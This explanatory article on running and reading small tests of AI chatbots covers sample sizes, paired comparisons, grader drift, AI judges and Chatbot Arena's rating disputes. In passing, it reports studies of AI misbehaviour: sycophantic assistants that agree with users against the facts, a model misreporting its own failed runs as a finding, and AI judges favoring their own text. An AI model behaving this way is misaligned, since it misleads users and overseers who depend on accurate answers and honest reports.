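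Guidance for small tests has improved since then. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests of fewer than 100 cases and also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the test's own results, because it overstated certainty in nearly every setting. A free program, evalstats, selects a suitable method for a spreadsheet of results. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a cutoff Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. Official guidance is less helpful to the owner. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, doesn't cover how to build one's own tests or interpret the results.

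### Comparing two assistants

Suppose the owner tries a second assistant, which passes six messages out of ten. Its Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%, and most of that range overlaps with the first assistant's 49% to 94%. Intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so it helps to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If both assistants had a true pass rate of 70% and each received its own ten messages, their scores would differ by two or more messages 46% of the time.

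The owner can do better by giving both assistants the same messages and comparing their results on each one. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Second assistant passes | Second assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First assistant passes** | 5 | 3 |
| **First assistant fails** | 1 | 1 |

The six messages on which the assistants did equally well favor neither, and three of the other four favor the first assistant. If the assistants were equally good, each of those four would be like a coin toss. Four tosses have 16 possible outcomes, ten of which split three to one or four to nothing in either direction. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 10/16, or 0.625, so the result is no evidence of a difference. This calculation is called a sign test. Arawjo recommends a less cautious version, the McNemar mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed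 split. It gives 0.375, still far above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

With the ordinary sign test, the owner would need at least six disagreements, all in favor of the same assistant, to get a p-value below 0.05. Six would give 0.031 (2/64), and five would give 0.063.

Pairing helps most when both assistants tend to fail the same messages, because the difficulty of the messages then cancels out. To plan a comparison, the owner can use a simplified form of Miller's formula for the number of messages,

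n = 7.85 × v/d²,

where d is the true difference in pass rates and v measures how much the difference varies from message to message. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. For true pass rates of 80% and 60% on separate sets of messages, v is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.40, and each assistant needs about 80 messages. On shared messages, v is the share of disagreements minus d². If the assistants disagree on 24% of the messages, v is 0.20 and about 40 messages are enough.

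Detecting smaller differences takes far more messages. Telling a 95% pass rate from a 90% one takes about 430 messages per assistant when each assistant gets a separate set. In an example with a three-point difference, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example contains a slip, and its stated assumptions give about 730, but a shop owner is unlikely to write even that many.

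Counting wins across several tests has the same problem. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and has Dreadnought score higher on two of three benchmarks. It leads by about three points on each, but one benchmark has only 164 questions and the other has 250 questions translated into several languages, so both leads could be due to chance. The only reliable result is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on 5,000 math problems, even though Galleon won fewer tests.

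### Ten situations in five wordings

An owner who has run out of ideas may reach 50 cases by writing each of ten situations in five wordings. The five results for each situation partly repeat each other, because an assistant that wrongly accepts the story about an employee's promise in one wording will probably accept it in others.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

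1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of wordings per situation and ρ is the correlation between results within a situation. If ρ is 0, the wordings are as good as separate situations, and if it is 1, the extra wordings add nothing. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 cases carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. If the assistant passes all 50, the failure rate could still be about 16%, not the 6% that 50 independent passes would suggest. Even an unlimited number of wordings of these ten situations would be worth only 20 independent cases (10/0.5).

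The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real correlations vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a small model solve math problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. The correlation between variants of the same template was 0.74. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another, but scores on ten variants of each of ten templates varied by 9.2 points. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the time. For coding tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only 0.037. Wordings of a single refund request are probably more like the math variants, because they share everything that matters to the answer.

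Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage of text. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. A non-expert can handle this without a formula by combining the wordings of each situation into one score and counting each situation as one case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats each question and its paraphrases as a unit.

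Rewordings remain useful for detecting prompt sensitivity, but they can't stand in for situations the owner never thought of.

### Repeating runs or adding situations

Sending the same message several times reduces error from randomness in the assistant's replies, but not error from the owner's choice of messages. Whether that choice matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. By repeating runs, a tester can measure accuracy on the fixed set as precisely as they like. Measuring accuracy on all similar questions also requires enough questions.

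Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions, from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. So with 40 replies, the owner learns more about customers in general from 40 different messages than from 20 messages sent twice.

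Repeats are better when the claim is about one particular message. If the assistant gives in to the story about the employee's promise one time in five, a single attempt will probably miss this, and five attempts will miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The owner needs 14 attempts to get the chance of missing it below 5%.

Repeats also help in comparing two similar systems on the same cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons the randomness in the models' answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for a conventional test to detect it. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for qualities such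 as tone.

### Stopping early and reporting selectively

These figures apply only if the tester chose the number of cases in advance and reports every result. People who test chatbots out of curiosity, or to win an argument, often do neither.

Someone can keep trying questions until a chatbot fails one, then post the screenshot. If the chatbot fails 5% of such questions, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts. The failure is real, but readers can't tell whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth. They have the same problem when a hundred people each try one question and only those who saw a failure post it, even though none of them did anything wrong.

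Stopping at the first failure also distorts any failure rate calculated from the test. An owner who gets a failure on the third message and stops might report a rate of one in three. If the true rate is 5%, owners who stop this way will report 16% on average, because those who get an early failure report very high rates.

Comparisons have the same weakness. If an owner keeps sending messages to two equally good assistants and stops as soon as one has won three more disagreements than the other, the owner will always find a winner, after nine disagreements on average. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods gave a wrong ranking at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% for a single planned check. A method designed for continuous checking was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

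Testing many qualities also makes false findings more likely. The Free Republic committee planned to test ten. If two chatbots don't differ on any of them, and the committee tests each one separately at the 0.05 level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.005. Professional rankings need such corrections too. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons.

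Changing the criterion after reading the replies is a less obvious form of selection. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), AI analysts could try ten ways of analyzing data that contained no real effect. They reported an effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments instead of the expected 5%. When they had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. Similarly, an owner can refine the criterion on one batch of messages and measure the failure rate on a new batch.

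A tester can reasonably plan to end a long test early, once the interval is narrow enough for the decision, whatever the score is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers a Bayesian method for this, but warns that the result may be unreliable if earlier answers influence the choice of cases or the model changes during the test. The method does not justify a plan to stop when the result looks striking.

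### When a small test is enough

A handful of questions can still be enough, because many useful conclusions don't require a precise rate. One verified failure shows that the failure can happen. Wang makes a similar point about successes. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one, because the chance of solving it by luck is close to zero. A right answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, since guessing succeeds half the time.

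The same test result can prove that a model produces harmful replies and be evidence that it produces them at a lower rate. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and asks whether the true rate of harmful replies is 1% or 0.5%. Exactly one harmful reply proves that the model can produce them. But that result is about seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful replies on average.

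Small tests can also detect large problems. An assistant that fails half of all forbidden requests would pass ten in a row about once in 1,000 tests. If one assistant passes all ten messages and another passes four of the same ten, the first does better on all six messages where their results differ, which is enough for a sign test to show a statistically significant difference.

A small test catches more errors when its cases are varied. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) estimated how many test cases are needed to expose errors in AI-written formal descriptions of programs. A small number of varied cases usually caught a faulty description, and later cases mostly repeated failures already found. With very few cases, however, every model looked better than it was.

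A personal decision may also need less certainty than a published claim. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods give the probability that one model is better than another, which is often what a person choosing between them wants to know. If one assistant passed eight messages out of ten and the other passed six, the probability that the first is better is about 82%, assuming the owner treats the two scores as independent and considered every pass rate equally likely before the test. If the assistants cost the same and the owner has to pick one today, picking the first makes sense. But 82% is not enough to justify publishing a review that calls it better, because that claim would be wrong about one time in five.

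The owner can also estimate what the worst plausible failure rate would cost. Suppose the shop receives 20 forbidden requests a month and the average refund is $40. After ten clean passes, the failure rate could still be 26%, or about five wrongly promised refunds a month, costing roughly $200. An owner who can afford that may reasonably stop at ten messages. If the shop sold $4,000 machines, it could still lose about $20,000 a month after the same ten passes.

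### Cases needed for each claim

The numbers below count different situations, not rewordings or repeats. They assume the 95% standard and, for planned comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rate claims, the messages must also be a random sample of the requests the claim covers.

| Type of claim | What the owner wants to say | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The assistant can promise a forbidden refund | 1 verified failure |
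| Existence | A search would probably have found a failure that occurs 5% of the time | 59 |
| Rate | It fails less than 26% of the time | 10 passes, no failures |
| Rate | It fails less than 10% of the time | 29 passes, no failures |
| Rate | It fails less than 5% of the time | 59 passes, no failures |
| Rate | It fails less than 1% of the time | 299 passes with no failures, or 472 with one |
| Rate | It fails about 10% of the time, give or take 5 points | About 140 |
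| Comparison | One assistant is better than another, from shared messages | At least 6 disagreements, all in its favor |
| Comparison | One passes 80% and the other 60% | About 80 each, or about 40 shared messages if they mostly fail the same ones |
| Comparison | One passes 95% and the other 90% | About 430 each, fewer with shared messages |
| Change | The assistant is worse than last month | As for a comparison, with the same messages in both months |

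## Whether non-experts can judge the answers

Sample size calculations assume that the tester marks every reply correctly. Suppose the assistant breaks the refund policy in 10% of its replies and the owner notices only half of these failures. The test will show a failure rate of about 5%, and sending more messages will narrow the margin of error around that figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

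How well people can judge replies depends on what they know about the right answer. The shop owner can check a reply against the refund policy, which they know. Whether a reply sounds friendly enough is a matter of preference. But an owner who asks the assistant how consumer law applies to a faulty kettle may have no idea what the answer should be. Valid tests are hardest to write in that case, because the owner can only judge how convincing the answer looks.

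### Judging work you know

People who know the right answer mostly need to judge carefully and use a clear criterion. The teenagers who audited TikTok's filter did both when they counted beards and wrinkles, and their figures were close to the researchers'.

The research group Epoch AI used its staff's knowledge of their own jobs in the same way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI models the group's regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grading the results by the standards the group applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. A shop owner needs a similar rule about which requirements are essential. A reply that promises a forbidden refund fails, even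 if it meets the other three requirements by being polite, citing the policy and giving the right date.

Knowing the work also helps people catch plausible-sounding errors. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who had never run such an experiment could easily have believed it.

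### Matters of preference

Experts and ordinary readers can disagree about which of two stories is better written, and there is no answer key to check them against. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon had 28 trained writers and three language models write short passages in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Nearly all the writers were in or had completed graduate creative-writing programs. The same 28 writers and 131 lay judges then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

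When the models worked from the same prompt as the writers, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI's. The two groups disagreed less after the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works. The experts then preferred the AI passage 62% of the time, and the lay judges still preferred it.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. The experts' verdict isn't automatically correct, because they had competed against the models and their shared training may have given them similar tastes.

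Whose judgment is valid depends on the claim. Lay judges are the right people to ask whether ordinary readers will enjoy a text, but experts can better predict what a literary editor will think. The owner's opinion of the assistant's tone can support the claim that the owner likes it, but a claim that customers like it needs customers' opinions. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes also rely on such preferences.

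### The gap between accuracy and approval

A preference can't stand in for a judgment of accuracy, because people may like an assistant for other reasons. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied this with sycophantic AI, meaning AI that agrees with users and flatters them even when independent judgment would serve them better. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. They instructed another version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and criticize gently, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts.

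The researchers first tested the four versions on existing benchmarks. All of them scored between 53% and 54% on neutral exam questions, so the instructions had barely changed what the model could answer. But their accuracy differed widely when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

In the first of two user studies, the researchers randomly assigned 200 people in the United States to one version each. Participants discussed three contested policies, such as a four-day workweek, with their version and rated it on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher each other version scored than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

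| Version | Accuracy after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants liked the most reliable version least and trusted it 0.52 points less than the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Their ratings of the other three versions didn't differ significantly, although accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% for the baseline to 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Someone choosing among the four by satisfaction would have had little reason to avoid the strongly sycophantic one, which gave in almost every time.

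These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, so participants didn't rate the errors in the table. The instructions also changed the versions' warmth, not just their willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself.

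In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the revised emails about 0.3 points higher than the originals on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions. But the emails were fairly easy to write, so a difference might appear only in harder work.

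### When the tester doesn't know the answer

People who depend on an AI can be misled by a wrong answer that looks right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, had 300 people rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers. A language model had written the rest, and physicians had sorted those into accurate and inaccurate. Participants found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. The study used an early model, and current models make fewer such errors, but readers who can't recognize an error can still be misled when one occurs.

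Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt where the model was unsure. A tester who gives marks for thoroughness or a confident tone may therefore reward qualities that have little to do with being right.

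Sycophancy adds another difficulty, because the answer may repeat the tester's own mistake. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help with a technical task kept novices from correcting their misconceptions. A tester can easily cause sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's own benchmarks, the baseline version gave more positive feedback when a user said they really liked a piece of work than when they didn't say so, in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A tester should therefore ask the question without revealing which answer they expect or hope for.

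Asking "Are you sure?" is a popular check, but it shows how a model responds to doubt more than whether its answer was right, since a model may abandon a correct answer or keep a wrong one. In a benchmark built on this question, the four model versions changed their answers incorrectly between 4.2% and 15.4% of the time.

Describing a dispute from each side in separate conversations works better. In 392 of 1,591 pairs (24.6%), the baseline version told both parties to the same conflict that they weren't in the wrong. The shop owner could ask about a dispute over a faulty kettle once as the seller and once as the buyer. If the assistant tells each that the law is on their side, the owner can tell, without knowing any law, that at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers prove much less, since an assistant can make the same mistake every time.

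To estimate how often the answers are wrong, the owner needs to know the right ones. An official website may give some of them, and a lawyer could check a sample of the assistant's other answers. The sample has to include difficult questions, because an assistant that does well on questions whose answers are easy to find may do worse on the ones the owner needs help with.

### Criteria that change during grading

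Even people who know what they want may not be able to write it all down in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's output and turn their criteria into automatic checks. Although people need criteria to grade outputs, the participants worked out theirs partly by grading. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to do. The researchers call these changes criteria drift.

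Drift can undermine a test meant to apply one fixed standard. Suppose the owner passes "I'm sure we can sort something out" early on, then fails a nearly identical reply an hour later after seeing what such vagueness leads to. The failure rate now mixes two standards. If the owner graded one assistant first and another later, the second may look worse only because the owner had become stricter.

But drift is also how people discover what they want. The owner may never have considered whether an assistant can offer store credit instead of a refund until a reply does so. Experts make such discoveries too. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) asked 19 specialists in psychology, communication and related fields to review tests of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing. One test checked whether a chatbot encourages "real-world"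 social connection, and reviewers asked whether meeting people online should count. Other reviewers wanted to distinguish supporting a learner's reasoning from just giving step-by-step instructions. In ten of 33 assessments, reviewers recommended changing the description of what a test measured.

To allow for both effects, the owner can grade about 20 practice replies, write down every decision with an example, and then grade a fresh batch without changing the criterion. If the fresh batch exposes a serious gap in the criterion, the owner can fix it and regrade the whole batch, but should then treat that batch as practice and measure the rate on new replies.

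### Blind grading and a second grader

People sometimes change their standards after learning who or what wrote an answer, even though the answer itself is the same. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers in their study after telling them that AI had written passages they preferred. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

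Blind grading prevents this by hiding which system produced each answer. An employee can copy the replies from two assistants into a spreadsheet, replace the assistants' names with codes and shuffle the rows. If the owner becomes stricter or more lenient while grading, shuffling spreads the effect across both assistants. A distinctive style may still reveal which assistant wrote a reply, and blinding doesn't stop the owner from favoring long or flattering answers. The owner can reduce that bias by deciding whether each reply follows the policy before giving any mark for tone.

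A second person should grade at least some of the replies without seeing the owner's marks. Two groups of experts checked ImpactBench's AI judge. Ten internal experts saw its verdicts and said whether they were correct. They disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about another 12.6%. External experts gave their own ratings, and the judge's verdict differed from the majority's in 16.7% of cases. The groups reviewed different conversations, so this doesn't prove that seeing a verdict makes people accept it, but independent marks avoid that risk without adding work.

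When graders disagree, they should discuss why, since one of them may have marked carelessly or the criterion may have a gap. A second grader is little help when neither person knows the right answer. For example, two people without medical training can both find a dangerous answer convincing.

### What an AI judge does

Grading hundreds of replies is tedious, so many testers hand the work to an AI judge, and some testing software has one built in. ImpactBench is a useful example because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe each step and checked the result against people. They ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, as follows:

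1. One language model plays a user with a particular problem and talks to the model under test for up to six turns, pressing it at planned moments.
2. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the whole conversation and a definition of one behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning.
3. The judge decides whether the behavior occurred and gives a reason in one to three sentences.
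4. A program turns this into a pass or a fail, depending on whether the behavior is desirable or harmful.

The judge isn't told which behaviors count as good or what the simulated user was trying to provoke, but it is given a rule for conflicting evidence. In one conversation, a user weighing a job offer grew frustrated with balanced advice, and the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it said it had sounded too certain. A judge that considered only the last reply would miss the earlier failure. The shop owner needs a similar rule for an assistant that promises a refund in its third message and withdraws the promise in its fifth.

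An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same conversation. The judge graded 240 conversations three times each with nothing changed, and it gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them. The other 42 conversations passed or failed partly by chance. The judge was more consistent about harmful behaviors (90%) than desirable ones (75%), perhaps because it is easier to tell whether a chatbot used a pet name than whether it supported someone's thinking.

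### Measuring agreement with people

The owner can check whether an AI judge applies the criterion as intended by grading a sample of replies and comparing those marks with the judge's. Suppose the results for 100 replies are as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner passes** | 86 | 4 |
| **Owner fails** | 6 | 4 |

The judge and the owner agree on 90 of the 100 replies, even though the judge missed six of the ten failures. A judge that passed every reply would have agreed with the owner just as often.

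Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is much lower at 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The owner passes 90% of the replies and the judge 92%. If their marks were unrelated, both would pass 82.8% of the replies (0.90 × 0.92) and both would fail 0.8% (0.10 × 0.08), so they would agree on 83.6% by chance. They actually agreed on 90%, which is 6.4 points above chance out of a possible 16.4, and 6.4/16.4 is 0.39.

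Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes, so the owner should also look at the table. This judge reports eight failures and the owner found ten, so its estimate of the failure rate is fair. But only four of its eight are failures by the owner's standard. An owner who used the judge to find and fix bad replies would miss six of the ten.

ImpactBench's judge had lower raw agreement but did better on this measure. It matched the majority of the external experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667, which implies that chance would have produced about 50% agreement. That is good evidence that the judge tended to agree with the experts, but only 36 conversations, covering four of the benchmark's 809 behaviors, had ratings from several experts. If the 83.3% figure covers all 36, the judge matched the majority on 30, and the Wilson interval for its agreement runs from 68% to 92%.

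The experts often disagreed with each other. Pairs of them gave the same rating 70% to 73% of the time for three of the behaviors, but only 44% of the time for the fourth, which was whether the chatbot guided a learner step by step toward their own solution. The experts could also choose "borderline", which makes exact agreement harder. Even so, nobody can measure an AI judge's accuracy on a behavior that experts can't agree on.

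High agreement also doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. The reviewers considered the example conversations an adequate test of the behavior in 20 of the 33 assessments and were unsure in ten. For one set of harmful behaviors, in which chatbots intrude on users' planning, all ten models failed every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the criterion and the verdicts need checking before anyone blames the models. An owner who sees every assistant fail every case should likewise suspect the test.

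### Known biases of AI judges

When an AI judge compares two answers, the order in which it reads them can affect its choice. To guard against this, Naveed and Fain had their judge compare each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The owner can do the same and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023) that AI judges can also favor long answers. Human graders have the same weakness, so using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove it.

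A judge may also favor text it wrote. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early experiment with GPT-4 and two weaker models, had each model score summaries of the same article from one to five. If a model gave another model's summary 2 and its own 3, the other model's share of the total was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4; equal scores would give 0.5. A low share could mean that the other summary was worse, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies the bias persisted after researchers accounted for quality. The models may recognize their own work or just favor a familiar style.

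Such favoritism does the most harm when the work isn't good enough. Epoch AI repeated its workplace tests with newer systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a company let models like these grade themselves, even a mild bias could lead it to accept work that its staff would have sent back.

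Self-preference seems to depend on the task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that anyone can check, and found little or no self-preference. This is a reason to ask a judge narrow questions, such as "Does the reply promise money back?", rather than which reply is better.

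ImpactBench's judge answers narrow questions about one conversation at a time, which should limit favoritism. Still, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It came second to GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, both for showing desirable behaviors and for avoiding harmful ones. The ranking may well be right, but a second judge from another company would make it more convincing. The owner should also choose a judge from a different model family than the assistant's.

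A different judge can't make up for a missing answer key. For refunds, the owner can give the judge the policy and check a sample of its marks. For a legal question that the owner can't answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the same error as the assistant's. If the judge and the assistant agree, the owner can't tell whether they are both right.

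## Crowdsourced benchmarks and public testing events

A shop owner who writes and grades every case alone is limited to one person's time, imagination and taste. Crowdsourced projects pool the work of many people, usually in one of three ways. On voting sites, visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Other projects collect test questions from contributors and put them to many models. At public testing events, people spend an hour or a day looking for failures, and reviewers decide which ones count. Votes can support claims about which model people prefer, and contributed questions can support claims about how often a model answers correctly. Event reports can show that a failure is possible.

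### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known voting site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organization LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, which had collected more than five million votes by the time it shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labeled A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply the same grading scale.

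The site has to turn these votes into one ranking, although some models never meet. It first used Elo, the rating system of chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. A blog post from the operators, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains why they replaced it. Most models don't change, and LMSYS had the whole history of votes. It therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable, whatever order they came in. As in chess, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

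P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a 100-point lead raises the leader's chance to 64%. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo ranked first with 1217 points and an older version of GPT-4 had 1153, so voters would have preferred the newer model about 59% of the time.

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. The ratings that best fit these votes put A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If 100 voters then compare A with C and split evenly, no set of ratings can match all three results. The best-fitting ratings are now the ones that predict each model's actual total number of wins. With B at 1000, A is rated 1023 and C 977.

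| Comparison | Share the first model actually won | Share the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53% |
| B against C | 60% | 53% |
| A against C | 50% | 57% |

A single rating can't show that one model does unusually well against another. This matters when models have different strengths. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on movie recommendations. A shop owner would therefore learn more from a ranking based on tasks like their own, and Arena now publishes separate rankings for several occupations.

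The number of votes limits how precise a rating can be. A rating based on n votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, ignoring ties. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and at 1,000 votes the 95% interval is about ±22 points. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above that model's interval.

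### Whose preferences the votes record

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by having graduate students judge samples of the same comparisons. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts. They agreed with the site's users 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the difference between the two rates came from users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

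Such mistakes can make the better model's lead look smaller than it is, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this. Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a small Llama model in 81% of the sampled comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. Careless voting would produce this pattern. If a fifth of the votes are random, a model that would win 88% of careful votes will still come out ahead, but with only about 80% of all votes (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50%).

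A preference that most voters share does more damage, because it can put the wrong model first. If voters like long answers, a wordy model will gain points for its length. Arena corrects for this with what its *FAQ* calls style control. The calculation adds a term for a feature of the answers, estimates how much that feature sways voters, and leaves the effect out of the rating. In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct two more biases in votes it collects during ordinary chats, where voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. The method can correct only for features that somebody has thought of and can measure, and an answer's truth is much harder to measure than its length.

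The voters aren't representative of the public either. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. A published set of 33,000 prompts from the site contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. People who want to know whether a model suits literature students or customers with broken kettles will find few voters like themselves.

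The voters and their prompts also change over time, which makes it hard to show that a model has changed. In 2023 LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 had 1201 points and the June version only 1152. The update may have made the model worse, but the voters might have changed over the summer, or the June version might have been compared with stronger models. LMSYS brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. This was a much better test because the same public judged both versions at the same time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines a related possibility, that voters' standards rise as they get used to better models. If so, an unchanged model could please people less each month.

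### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules had distorted its ranking. They analyzed two million comparisons involving 243 models. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as inside experience of how the site worked.

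Their main objection was that a company could test many versions of a model anonymously and then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been identical, their ratings would have differed slightly by chance. With a standard error of 11 points, the highest rating would have been about 22 points too high on average. A tester who tries many questions and reports only the most striking result makes the same mistake.

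Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the scores didn't differ meaningfully because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company allowed to choose between two scores can publish the higher one.

The size of the advantage is less clear. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while its text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The standard error formula gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain that comes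 from luck.

But real versions also differ in ways that voters notice. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If voters really prefer one version, the company has learned something useful by testing both. The operators made this argument in a statement on X, reported by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people's preferences.

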